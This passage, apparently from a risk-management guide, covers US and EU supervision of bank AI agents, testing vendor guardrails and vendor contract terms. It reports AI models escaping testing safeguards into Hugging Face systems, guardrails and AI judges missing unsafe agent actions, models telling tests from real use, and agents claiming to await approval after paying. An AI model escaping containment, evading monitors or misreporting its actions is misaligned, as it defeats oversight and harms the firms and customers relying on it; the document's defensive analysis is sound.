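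The OCC filled part of this gap on 4 November with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super Intelligence" is the US administration's term for AI, not for a new or more powerful technology, and the OCC defines it using the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. The bulletin introduces a framework for the OCC's own examiners, with sixteen components grouped into six pillars. The last column of the table applies each pillar to the bank's refund agent.

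| Pillar | What the examiner considers | Question about the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the agent may carry out | Do the platform's permissions match the bank's written list? |
| Risk | The consequences if an output or action is unfit for its purpose | How much could the agent wrongly pay out before somebody noticed, and could the bank recover it? |
| Control | What may prevent unauthorised, inappropriate or unsafe actions | Who can change the $100 hold? |
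| Oversight | Who monitors the agent and who is accountable for its use | Which manager answers for it, and what reports does that person see? |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can detect, contain and recover from a failure while critical work continues | Can employees process refunds if the bank stops the agent? |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls continue to work | How does the bank know that the vendor's last update left the hold intact? |

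The framework also illustrates how a bank may sort its uses of AI into risk tiers. The tiers depend on a use's potential consequences, how much authority the bank gives the AI and the degree of human oversight, rather than on how advanced the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may pose more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps employees with internal drafts. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists further factors, such as whether a decision is reversible, how sensitive the data is and how broad the agent's permissions are.

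Uses with more serious consequences may call for tighter limits on autonomy, more direct human oversight and more independent validation. A bank could reduce the risk of its refund agent by narrowing the agent's permissions, without changing the model or the vendor. If it lowers the threshold for holding refunds for approval from $100 to $20, employees will see more of them before the money leaves. This helps less if the approvers become so busy that they stop reading the requests.

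Component 2.9, on third-party and vendor risk, sits in the assurance pillar with testing, documentation and internal audit. This placement makes sense for a bought agent because the bank usually can't inspect the vendor's code or the model's training, so it has to rely on evidence that the controls still work. Evidence gathered at purchase becomes less reliable with every update.

Suppliers also matter in other components. A bank's reliance on third-party or continuously updated models may affect how often it tests an agent and how independent the testers should be. A change of provider or model may be a reason to reconsider privacy. Internal reports may cover concentrated dependencies, such as five agents from different vendors that all rely on the same model developer.

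The framework sets no enforceable standard. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess their own AI against it. The framework guides only the OCC's examiners, so a bank that answers mainly to the Federal Reserve or the FDIC may face different questions. The April model guidance and the September proposal on suppliers are also unenforceable.

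Examiners can still act on breaches of law and on what US banking law calls unsafe or unsound practices. In August the OCC and the FDIC narrowed that power too. PwC's *OCC and FDIC MRA standards and Iran sanctions* (2026) describes a final rule that defines an unsafe or unsound practice and sets a higher bar for Matters Requiring Attention, the formal notices in which examiners tell a bank to fix something. A US bank is now probably less likely to get into trouble for keeping sparse records on its vendor than for harm the agent does to customers or to the bank's finances.

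### What examiners ask, and how banks have limited their agents

Unenforceable guidance still has some influence, because examiners ask about the same subjects in person. By mid-2026, the OCC and the Federal Reserve were discussing AI in every routine examination, according to *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026), which relies on a Reuters report with three unnamed sources. The agencies had not required any particular practice and treated these discussions mainly as fact-finding.

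Examiners ask what technical limits a bank has placed on its AI, how people review the results and whether the bank can shut a system down in an emergency. They also ask which employees have the authority to step in, whether there is a documented backup plan and whether an AI tool uses information without authorisation. The last question is relevant to agents because an agent with broad credentials can combine records that no single employee would see together.

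Examiners ask whether a bank's AI vendors and their subcontractors meet governance and security standards comparable to the bank's own. The bank must also show how it would separate itself from a vendor whose system has been compromised. A bank that worked through the five stages for its refund agent would have most of these answers on file. The hardest answer to provide concerns the model developer, with which the bank may have no contract.

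Banks have meanwhile acted without waiting for rules. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) reports that several large and mid-sized banks restricted their own agents after OpenAI models escaped their testing safeguards and got into systems at Hugging Face and other organisations. Several of these banks set up internal teams to examine their systems. Unnamed sources described the measures:

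- separating agents from critical systems and from other technology
- restricting the credentials, activities and systems available to each agent
- keeping passwords and records out of agents' reach
- limiting how long an agent can keep working
- isolating test environments from the systems that run daily operations
- preparing backup plans in case the bank has to shut an agent down

The report covers agents that banks developed internally. Banks had already been blocking outside companies' agents from operating inside customer accounts. But the measures are at least as useful for a bought platform, because the bank can apply most of them in its own systems. If the bank's payment system rejects any refund above $100 that lacks an employee's approval, a faulty update at the vendor can't remove that limit. However, the bank may need the vendor's software to enforce the time limit.

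These restrictions can slow adoption. One source told Reuters that the Hugging Face incident had discouraged banks from adopting the latest models. However, Tolomia reported in July that JPMorgan Chase intended to deploy agents later in the year that can work for hours without human intervention.

### The stricter European version

The EU has made many of the same practices legally binding through the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms and most other regulated financial businesses. DORA covers their use of information and communication technology (ICT) services, a category broad enough to include an agent platform that a vendor runs in the cloud.

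DORA starts from the same principle as the American approach. Under Article 28, a financial firm that uses ICT suppliers remains fully responsible at all times for complying with DORA and with financial services law. The two differ in what the firm must do to meet that responsibility.

The firm must keep a register of all its contracts for ICT services, mark those that support a critical or important function, and give the register to its supervisor on request. For those contracts, the official templates also cover subcontractors that underpin the service. A bank whose lending agent supports such a function would therefore probably have to list the model developer as well as the platform vendor. Under the 2023 US guidance, a bank should also keep an inventory of its suppliers, but the September proposal would let it leave out many low-risk ones, such as those that do clerical work.

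Article 30 requires every ICT contract to describe the service, state where the supplier will process data, set service levels and give the firm termination rights. The supplier must also help during an incident, either free of charge or at a price agreed beforehand. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also give the firm and its supervisor rights of access, inspection and audit, and include reporting duties, tested contingency plans and a transition period on exit. A European bank therefore can't lawfully accept a vendor's refusal to grant audit rights for such a function, whereas an American bank can.

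DORA deals with subcontracting mainly through the direct supplier. The contract must specify whether the supplier may subcontract a critical or important function, and on what conditions. Before signing, the firm must consider whether a long or complicated chain of subcontractors would prevent it from monitoring the service. A supplementary regulation from 2025 also requires the supplier to announce material changes to the chain in advance and allows the firm to object. If the model developer counts as a subcontractor, a vendor would have to notify a bank before switching the bank's lending agent to another developer's model.

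For these functions, the firm also needs an exit strategy, with documented and tested plans for moving the service elsewhere without interrupting its business. The EU's financial supervisors can designate an ICT supplier as critical to the financial sector and then oversee it directly by requesting information, inspecting it and issuing recommendations. This helps banks because a supervisor can obtain answers that a single customer can't.

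Much of this protection depends on what the agent does. A function is critical or important if its disruption would materially harm the firm's financial performance, its services or its compliance with the law. A lending agent may well qualify, but an agent that refunds disputed fees may not, in which case the bank gets only the shorter list of contract terms. DORA also has no rules specific to AI agents, so a bank could have every required clause in its contract and still rely on an approval hold that doesn't work.

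Some participants in the trade groups' roundtable considered DORA too prescriptive, especially on subcontractors, and preferred the American guidance because it lets banks judge risk for themselves. But banks also reported that detailed American guidance helps them negotiate, because they can point to it when a vendor hesitates to hand over information. A binding list like DORA's should help even more, because a vendor that rejects it can't sell to EU banks for their most important work.

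### Whether banks can do what regulators ask

The Consumer Bankers Association and its three partners published their paper in May 2026, after a roundtable with banks, technology suppliers, and current and former regulators. Anthropic, JPMorgan Chase and Fiserv took part, but that doesn't mean they endorse the paper. The four groups represent banks and financial technology companies, so they have an interest in lighter supervision. Even so, they wanted to keep the 2023 guidance, including its structure and detail. They complained that some examiners treat it as a fixed checklist while others apply it more loosely.

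#### Bargaining power

Banks often can't get the information, audit rights or contract protections they want from dominant suppliers, particularly in cloud computing and AI. The trade groups therefore ask regulators not to criticise a bank for lacking information that is not commercially available. The complaint is credible for agents because a few developers supply the models for most prominent agents. A bank that rejects one platform because of the developer's secrecy may find that the next one uses the same developer's models, and a small bank is unlikely to get that developer to change its terms.

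This is a good reason not to blame the bank for a gap in its file, but a weaker reason to excuse it for connecting the agent to its payment system anyway. A bank that can't learn how a model behaves can still give the agent read-only access, set a lower limit or enforce approvals in its own software. Similarly, under the 2023 guidance, a bank with little negotiating power should understand what it failed to get, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and, if it isn't, consider another supplier or doing the work itself. It may also negotiate jointly with other banks.

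The September proposal gives banks more leeway. The agencies acknowledge that a financial technology partner may have a short history, refuse visits or be unable to share some information. A bank may decide that other factors make up for this. Examiners would consider a bank's "reasonable judgment", and departing from the guidance would not by itself justify supervisory action. Banks could also pool their checks of suppliers through a consortium.

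The change suits Michelle Bowman, now the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision. As a Fed governor, she refused to support the 2023 guidance, pointing to the implementation aids that had accompanied the Fed's earlier version. In May 2026 she called for an assessment of whether supervisory guidance is "fit for the future".

But the proposal may weaken banks' position with their vendors. It drops the lists of factors to consider in contract negotiation and ongoing monitoring, the sort of details banks cite when they ask a vendor for something. The trade groups had warned in May about losing this leverage. If a vendor refused to share its logs, a bank would have less to fear from its examiner, but it would also find it harder to justify the request to the vendor.

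The proposal also replaces critical activities with higher-risk relationships, which Morrison Foerster summarises as those whose disruption could lead to a non-trivial violation of law or materially harm the bank's financial condition. This definition fits a cloud outage better than a failed constraint. When the approval hold on a refund agent stops working, the agent keeps running and pays refunds faster than before, so nothing is disrupted in the ordinary sense. A loss of $1.2 million also wouldn't materially harm a large bank. Unless the agent's errors might break the law, such a bank could reasonably class it as lower-risk and check on it less often.

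Regulators have done more about core providers, the companies that run a bank's basic account and transaction systems. On the day of the proposal, they also announced steps towards more oversight of these firms. They said that core providers sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt due diligence (Campbell, 2026, *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*). In saying so, they conceded the banks' point for one kind of dominant supplier. An agent platform or model developer isn't a core provider in the usual sense, so these steps may not directly help a bank that buys agents.

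#### Suppliers' suppliers

Banks also object that they can't supervise companies with which they have no contract. The industry calls a supplier's supplier a fourth party, and anyone further along the chain an nth party. The trade groups propose that a bank should check how well its direct supplier manages subcontractors and require that supplier to pass the bank's standards down the chain, but should not have to supervise every company in it. They say a bank would sometimes face legal obstacles even in asking to see its supplier's contract with a subcontractor.

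The 2023 guidance only partly answers this question. It recognises that overseeing subcontractors directly may be impractical, but the Consumer Bankers Association reads it to mean that a bank may need to monitor more closely if a subcontractor is integral to the service. A model developer is integral to almost any agent platform. Examiners were also asking about vendors' subcontractors in mid-2026, and Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes in the September proposal includes no limit on this responsibility, so a bank would be unwise to assume that it can ignore the developer.

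The groups' solution works better for data security than for the model's behaviour. A vendor can require a developer to encrypt data or report a breach, using the bank's wording almost unchanged. It can't do the same for the model's behaviour, because the developer doesn't know the bank's refund policy and the vendor doesn't control the training. But the vendor can test each new model version on the bank's own cases before switching to it, and the bank can reasonably demand this of the vendor without a contract with the developer.

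Another way to reduce the burden is to have someone else check the vendor once for many banks. In August 2026 the FDIC was working with trade groups on an independent body that would help certify whether banks' vendors meet federal guidelines, according to Clark Hill's *The FDIC Looks to Establish Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships* (2026). As a longer-term way to make vendors more accountable, the trade groups also list the Bank Service Company Act, which already lets federal regulators examine services that outside companies perform for banks.

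Certification would help most with what is the same for every customer, such as the vendor's finances, its security and how it tests updates, and less with the settings that one bank chose for one agent. If the bank mistakenly set the approval threshold at $10,000 instead of $100, a certified platform will still pay a $5,000 refund without approval, and only the bank can notice the mistake.

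## Finding out what a bought-in guardrail does and does not prevent

A filter can do everything its vendor promises and still let through an action that would hurt a particular customer. The vendor built it for thousands of firms, and only the retailer knows which refunds it considers unjustified. Buying a guardrail gives the retailer protection that it might not be able to build, but the retailer may then understand its own risk less well than a firm that had to work out each limit itself. Researchers have measured some of the ways this happens, while others have only been argued for.

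### Test results the buyer never sees

A firm that buys a filter, unlike one that writes its own, relies on the vendor to tell it which tests were run and which ones the filter failed. For the AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information on each of 30 agents and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. The 13 business platforms had the largest share of empty entries, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat assistants. Across all 30 agents, 25 disclosed no internal safety results and 23 had no information on outside testing. Only four had a safety report on the agent itself rather than the model underneath it.

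The researchers worked from public documents and ran no tests. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and four companies sent substantive comments. An empty entry therefore means that the vendor published nothing. The vendor may still have run tests, and a buyer may be able to get the results under a confidentiality agreement.

Published scores can mislead too, because a guardrail may do well on familiar prompts and badly on new ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten freely available guardrail models, which flag harmful requests. The best overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, classified 91.0% of prompts from public collections correctly but only 33.8% of 145 new prompts. One of IBM's models scored lower on the public prompts, at 56.2%, but higher on the new ones, at 49.7%.

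Qwen3Guard's training data may have included the public prompts, though Young could not prove it. He also wrote the new prompts in styles he expected to succeed, and tested no commercial products. The drop may therefore be a different size for a vendor's filter, but a buyer should still ask whether a score was measured on public prompts.

*OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, found a similar problem with actions. DeAction, a guardrail that other researchers had introduced with their own benchmark, ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and caught only 21% of the unsafe actions in OSGuard. The same model did better on explicitly unsafe actions when it was used as a guardrail with simpler instructions, judging 57.1% correctly, compared with 35.2% for DeAction.

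### Certificates and outside audits

Vendors that publish no test results often publish certificates. Staufer and colleagues found that HubSpot listed several for its Breeze platform, including SOC 2, and that an outside firm had tested whether it could break into the platform. HubSpot published neither the method nor the results of that test.

SOC 2 is an accountant's report on a service company's controls in areas such as security. According to Underhill (2026) in *SOC 2 Compliance Is Reshaping Enterprise Procurement*, buyers increasingly rely on these audits to judge vendors. A SOC 2 report can be good evidence that a vendor restricts access to its servers. But unless the auditor also tested the approval hold, the vendor could get a clean report even if the hold does nothing.

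Newer certificates cover more of what an agent does. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the AICPA (the American accountants' institute) and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company announced what they call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The review combines SOC 2 with technical tests of agents, which the assessors repeat every quarter. This is much better than a yearly review, but if the refund agent's hold failed just after one quarterly test, the retailer could lose its whole €1.2 million before the next.

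The largest model developers have promised outside audits as well. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
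- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses them
- an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The Accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. The six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

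The buyer of an agent platform will learn little about its constraints from these audits, which cover risks such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. A favourable audit of OpenAI might reassure the retailer that the model is less likely to hack somebody, but it would be no evidence that the vendor's code holds a €150 refund. Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce also sell agent platforms, and none is among the six.

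The Accord also leaves open who may carry out an audit, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. An evaluator might have helped design the controls it assesses. If it agreed to a narrow scope, customers might mistake its favourable report for an endorsement of the whole system. These gaps are real, although Desai's company sells accredited AI assurance and could gain from stricter rules about who may audit.

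Desai advises executives to find out, when choosing an AI vendor, who did an assessment, whether they had the right expertise, which safeguards they examined and what they left out. For a guardrail, a buyer should also ask which version and settings the assessors tested. If they tested the filter at its strictest setting and the retailer uses a looser one, the assessment doesn't cover the filter as the retailer uses it.

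### Losing expertise and relaxing checks

A firm that buys its guardrails has less reason to employ people who understand them. McKenzie (2026) argues in *Banks are outsourcing their AI strategies to their vendors* that banks are becoming accountable for decision-making systems they did not design and have no real insight into. An engineer who has built an approval step knows how such steps tend to break. Without such an engineer, a firm may ask its vendor good questions and still be unable to judge the answers. This argument is plausible, but it does not measure how much expertise firms lose.

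Staff may also check less because the product seems to do the checking for them. Compliance teams that skip checks on AI-generated output are nearly three times as likely to report a regulatory fine as teams that do the checks, according to *Compliance teams failing to check their own AI outputs, says report* (Hodge, 2026). But a badly run team might skip checks and also be fined for other reasons. The figure also doesn't show that buying a guardrail leads staff to check less.

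Checks might also lapse because of false alarms. *StepShield* (2026) compares ways to detect agents that have gone rogue. A guard that looks for fixed patterns caught 86% of the rogue cases but also flagged 78% of the harmless ones. Since only 8.1% of the cases were rogue, 91% of its alerts were false. An AI model acting as a judge caught 95.4% of the rogue cases and flagged 5.6% of the harmless ones, so about 40% of its alerts were false.

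Harmful requests probably make up much less than 8.1% of those a shop receives. If 50 of 50,000 requests were harmful, a judge with the same accuracy would catch about 48 of them and raise about 2,800 false alarms. An employee who has to read nearly sixty false alarms for every real alert may soon stop reading alerts carefully, even though the judge is accurate by the usual measures.

### What an update can change

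Even thorough tests of a guardrail are evidence only about the version tested, and the firm may not know when that version changes. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) studied one set of fixed rules and several AI judges that automatically approve or block an agent's proposed actions. For one judge, Yang requested Claude Opus 5, but the service answered with the older Opus 4.8 in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the substitution was a field recording which model had answered each call.

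Changing the version of the model that judges actions can change a guardrail's results considerably. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, the check missed 95 of 560 actions it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4 of 379 harmless ones. With the older Sonnet 4.6, it missed 21 and wrongly stopped 76. If a vendor replaced the older model with the newer one, its customers would see fewer blocked actions and might think the guardrail had improved, although it missed more than four times as many harmful actions.

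The version may not explain the whole difference. In an earlier run that also used Sonnet 4.6, with different instructions and larger batches, the judge missed 38 harmful actions and wrongly stopped 6 harmless ones. But a vendor can also change the judge's instructions in an update, and the customer usually can't see them.

### Why a specialist may still do better

A small firm may still be better off with a bought guardrail. A vendor with thousands of customers sees failures that one retailer might meet once in ten years, and it can fix them for everybody. The retailer may also have nobody who could build a filter.

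Yang's study contains some evidence for this. The fixed rules came from an existing product, whose developers added a rule when a test case exposed a gap. The standard rules did not cover cloud software, and they missed 46 of 87 harmful actions in a set of cases from that area. An add-on for cloud software caught 17 of those, though its developers had not used these cases to write it. A retailer could hardly have written that add-on itself. However, all four of Yang's AI judges also caught those 17 actions, so a firm already using one of them would have gained nothing from the add-on in these cases.

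*RAIL Guard* (2026) found a more modest benefit from guardrails for agents. At best, they reduced the share of unsafe tool calls from 10.6% to 7.1%, with no measurable loss in completed tasks. That makes them worth having, but about two thirds of the unsafe calls still went through.

Neither result compares a specialist's product with what a small firm could build, so the case for the specialist also rests partly on argument. That case is a good reason to buy a guardrail, but it doesn't justify leaving the guardrail untested.

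### Listing the harmful actions and testing them

A firm should start by writing down the actions that would do harm, and next to each one the constraint that should stop it. For the refund agent, part of the list might look like this:

| Harmful outcome | What should prevent it | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A refund above €100 goes out without approval | The platform's approval hold | Request refunds of €100, €101 and €5,000 |
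| A refund goes to someone who didn't pay for the order | A rule in the payment system | Ask for the money on a different card |
| One customer sees another's order | The agent's tool permissions | Ask about an order that belongs to a second test account |
| The agent closes a valid claim without paying | Staff review of closed claims | Submit a valid claim and check whether the money arrives |

If the firm can't fill in the middle column for some outcome, it has found a gap before running any tests. The last row is easy to forget. According to *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026), the AI models that guard agents, and the benchmarks for those models, mostly check for forbidden actions. Such a guard may not detect an agent's failure to do something it should have done.

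The firm should run the tests in a copy of its own systems, with its own tools, permissions, settings and languages, but without real money. It should judge the result by what the agent did, not by what it wrote. Testers should check the payment record, because an agent can report that it is waiting for approval after making the payment. In the *RAIL Guard* experiments, checking only the agent's text reduced unsafe tool calls from 10.6% to 8.1%, a difference that may be due to chance. For three of the four models, the text was a poor guide to what the agent did with its tools.

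The firm also has to decide beforehand what counts as a failure. One of Yang's judges referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions to a human reviewer. That judge missed 1.4% of the harmful actions if a referral counts as a catch, and 9.8% if it doesn't. The lower figure is right only if each referred action waits until somebody has reviewed it. If nobody is on duty at night, the higher figure applies to those hours.

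Some of the tests should be ordinary requests, to show how often the guardrail raises false alarms. The rate can vary even within one field. In *Poly-Guard* (2025), Amazon's Bedrock guardrail wrongly flagged about 11% of the harmless requests in one set based on lawyers' professional rules and about 6% in another. The firm should also write some new tests and keep them from the vendor, so that nobody can tune the guardrail to pass them.

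### What 300 clean tests prove

Suppose the retailer runs 300 independent tests of a constraint and it holds every time. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and it would be even lower at higher failure rates. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1%.

A 1% failure rate would mean 500 failures in 50,000 requests. If each were an unjustified refund of €200, the retailer would lose €100,000. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but 300 tests are too few to show that.

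After n clean tests, the exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n when n is large.

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 50,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 3% | about 1,500 |
| 300 | about 1% | about 500 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | about 50 |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | about 5 |

One failure in 300 tests raises the bound to about 1.6%, or nearly 800 failures in 50,000 requests. The retailer should then find out why the constraint failed. Repeating the tests until the constraint passes all 300 would make the bound meaningless.

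The calculation assumes the tests are independent. If the retailer asks for the same €150 refund in 300 different wordings, it learns much less than it would from 300 independent tests. This matters most for limits that ordinary code enforces, such as the approval hold, because code that stops one €150 refund will usually stop the next one too. For these limits, the retailer learns more from a few tests of each kind of refund, including those in other currencies, those in store credit and those requested while the approval service is down.

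The tests must also resemble the real requests. If they are easier, the true failure rate may be well above 1%. This assumption fails when there is fraud, because someone who finds a request that gets past the guardrail will repeat it. The failure rate then depends on how often that person tries, so tests based on typical customers can't put a limit on it.

The agent may also behave differently in a test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which makes testing before deployment less reliable. A test environment should therefore look as much like the real shop as possible, with realistic names, amounts and order histories. This matters less for limits enforced outside the model.

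### Whether a second layer helps

Many firms add a second guardrail to catch what the first one misses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the usual calculation, which multiplies the two miss rates. If each guardrail misses 1% of harmful requests and the two fail independently, together they let through 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose the second layer catches only half of what the first one misses. Together they let through 0.5%, or 250 in 50,000, which is fifty times as many. The second layer may still miss only 1% of all harmful requests, so the retailer can't see the problem from that layer's own score. It needs to know how well the second layer does on the requests that get past the first.

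Yang's results for two AI judges come close to this second case. Each judge missed 59 of the 560 harmful actions, or 10.5%. If they had failed independently, both would have missed about 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%. The second judge caught only 30 of the 59 actions that the first one missed.

Pairing the same judge with the fixed rules worked better. The rules alone missed 13.4% of the harmful actions, more than either judge, but they caught 52 of the 59 that the judge missed. The rules look for patterns in the text of an action and use no AI model, so they tend to make different mistakes from the judge. Adding a judge from another company was not clearly better than adding a second judge from the same company.

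These results don't prove that the rules and the judges fail independently, and nobody in the study adapted their actions to get past the checks. The rules also helped much less where they didn't fit the work. On the cloud cases, where the rules missed more than half of the harmful actions, they could stop only about half of what a judge let through, however much their mistakes differed from the judge's.

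Shared mistakes are an old problem in software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs written by different people to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than if their failures had been independent. Nogueira and colleagues recently found the same with programs written by twelve AI models for 224 problems. A majority vote among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as expected. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) treats it as an open question whether an agent's protective layers fail independently enough to provide assurance.

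A firm will struggle to measure whether good guardrails fail together. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) points out that researchers can't assess this if one safeguard hardly ever fails in testing. If the first layer misses 1% of harmful requests, testing 300 such requests will produce about three misses, too few to judge how well the second layer catches what the first lets through.

If the layers are separate limits, the firm can check the second by switching off the first in its test environment. For example, the retailer could disable the platform's approval hold and have the agent attempt a €150 refund. If the payment system rejects the refund, the second limit works without the first.

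The retailer must still check what could disable both limits at once. A filter and an approval hold on the same platform may depend on the same update, and two AI judges may run on the same model. A limit in the retailer's own payment system avoids these shared dependencies, unless the agent's credentials allow it to change the limit.

### Retesting, and stopping the agent without the platform

The retailer should repeat its tests when the vendor changes the platform or the model, and when it changes its own settings. If the new version might behave differently, the earlier 300 clean tests no longer support the 1% bound. For limits that either work or don't, far fewer tests may be enough. In the running example, a single test refund of €150 after the update would have revealed the failure.

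It therefore makes sense to test each coded limit automatically every day, because the vendor may not announce every change, and to save the larger set of tests for known updates. If the platform can record which model version answered each call, as Yang did, the retailer should turn that on and look for changes. The retailer should also add a new test for each real failure.

When a test fails, the firm has to be able to stop the agent. Staufer and colleagues found that 20 of the 30 agents had a documented pause or stop option. Four others, including HubSpot's Breeze and IBM's watsonx, could act autonomously but had no documented stop option. Even a good stop button may not work if the platform is faulty or the vendor's service is down.

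The firm therefore needs its own way to stop the agent. The retailer can revoke the agent's credential for the payment system, or set that system to reject all the agent's requests. It should name the employees who may do this, including at weekends, and let them act without first asking the vendor.

The retailer should also test whether it can stop the agent. One way is to start a batch of test refunds, cut off the agent's access and count how many refunds still go through. Some may go through because they were already in a queue, or because the agent has a second credential that nobody remembered.

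## Writing the contract and insuring what it leaves uncovered

Even a well-tested approval hold can fail, and the agent may pay out a lot of money before the retailer stops it. The contract largely determines how much of that money the vendor has to repay. A warranty is a promise about the product, for example that it works as its documentation describes. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from specified claims. A liability cap limits what one party can recover from the other, often to a multiple of the fees paid.

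### What the model developers promise

The retailer normally contracts with the platform vendor, and the vendor contracts with the model developer. The developer's terms still affect the retailer, because they limit what the vendor can recover when the model is at fault. They also bind the retailer directly if it connects its own account with the developer to the platform. The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* with the May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement.

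| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty on the service | None; customers take it "as is" | The service materially conforms to its documentation |
| Indemnity for the customer | Intellectual property claims only | Intellectual property claims only |
| Indemnity the customer owes | Claims about its inputs or prohibited uses | Claims about its content, its applications or use in breach of the agreement |
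| Cap | Fees for the previous 12 months | Payments in the previous 12 months |
| Exceptions to the cap | Indemnities | Indemnities, gross negligence, wilful misconduct and the customer's bills |
| Indirect losses | No liability, outside the indemnities | No liability, except for gross negligence, wilful misconduct and some breaches, such as of security duties |

This version of OpenAI's terms is not the newest, but the terms dated 1 January 2026 contain the same cap and the same exclusion of indirect losses. *OpenAI Business Terms*, from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in such documents, shows both.

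Anthropic's and OpenAI's indemnities cover only claims such as copyright infringement, so neither helps when an agent sends money to the wrong person. Even for the claims they do cover, a vendor whose agent runs on another company's platform would at least face a dispute over whether it is protected. Anthropic excludes claims that arise from combining its service with technology it didn't supply. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) exclude output that the customer used in combination with other companies' products, and also withdraw the protection if the customer disabled or ignored a relevant safety feature.

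OpenAI's agreement also requires its customer, usually the platform vendor, to indemnify OpenAI. If a shopper sues OpenAI over something the refund agent did, and the claim relates to the customer's own application, the customer has to cover the resulting damages and legal costs. The cap doesn't limit what the customer owes.

OpenAI and Anthropic both leave responsibility for an agent's actions with the customer. Under OpenAI's current service terms, users are responsible for what its own personal agents, called Dots, and "related agentic features" do, including any payments they make. Users must also set appropriate limits and review the agent's actions. OpenAI added this section on 30 September 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026). The section may not cover an agent that a platform vendor built on OpenAI's models, but the main agreement already makes the customer responsible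 for all activity under its account. Anthropic has a similar clause and lets the customer decide where human review is appropriate.

A buyer should also find out whether any part of the agent is still in beta. OpenAI accepts no liability for its beta services, and Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit its liability for its own to $1,000 or twelve months' fees, whichever is lower. A beta feature may be fine for drafting replies to customers, but those terms make it a poor choice for controlling payments.

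### What the platform vendors promise

In the AI clause of its *Main Services Agreement* (2026), Salesforce commits to responsible development and to processing customer data only on the customer's documented instructions, but makes no promise about what an agent will do. The customer is responsible for how other companies' applications work with the platform, and Salesforce doesn't warrant those applications, even ones it has labelled "certified". If the retailer's agent paid refunds through a connector from Salesforce's marketplace and the connector ignored the hold, the retailer would have to take this up with the connector's maker.

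The same agreement forbids customers from accessing the services for "monitoring their availability, performance or functionality", or for other benchmarking or competitive purposes. Read literally, the ban could cover a daily test refund that checks whether the hold still works, although the reference to competition suggests that Salesforce is worried about rivals. OpenAI prohibits bypassing its protective measures, which is what a tester tries to do. A customer that breaches this rule loses its own protection against claims for indirect losses. A firm that follows the testing advice in the previous section should therefore get written permission first.

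Microsoft's terms for Copilot Studio depend heavily on which model the customer chooses. According to *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026), by the software licensing adviser SAMexpert, Microsoft covers copyright claims over the platform's output as long as the customer keeps the required safety measures in place. A customer that connects an external model loses this cover for that model's output, unless the model runs in Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service and meets that service's requirements. Microsoft's customer agreement gives no warranty and accepts no liability for other companies' products, and it makes the customer solely responsible for using them.

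Vendors can change these terms during the contract. In June 2026 Microsoft moved its terms for models such as Grok, Llama and Mistral to a documentation page that it can alter without formal notice. It also deleted the sentence in its product terms that named Copilot Studio as covered for copyright claims. The cover continued under a separate page, but Microsoft's description of the update didn't mention the deletion. Microsoft (2026) publishes a log of changes, which included new wording on Copilot Studio in October, but the June omission means a customer can't rely on the log alone. Salesforce (2025) can change its AI usage policy with immediate effect by posting a new version, and it treats any violation as a material breach of the main agreement. On the day it signs, a buyer should save a copy of every page its contract refers to.

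Some often-repeated figures suggest that AI vendors promise less than other software vendors. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* reports them, using data from TermScout, a company that rates contracts. In the sample, 88% of AI vendors capped their liability, compared with 81% of vendors of ordinary online software. Only 17% of the AI contracts contained a warranty tied to the documentation, compared with 42% for ordinary software. Mack doesn't say how many contracts were sampled, and State of AI, a website that collects such statistics, dates the figures to March 2025. They are a good reason to look for a documentation warranty, but too weak to show what is normal for agent platforms today.

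### How much of €1.5 million the retailer can recover

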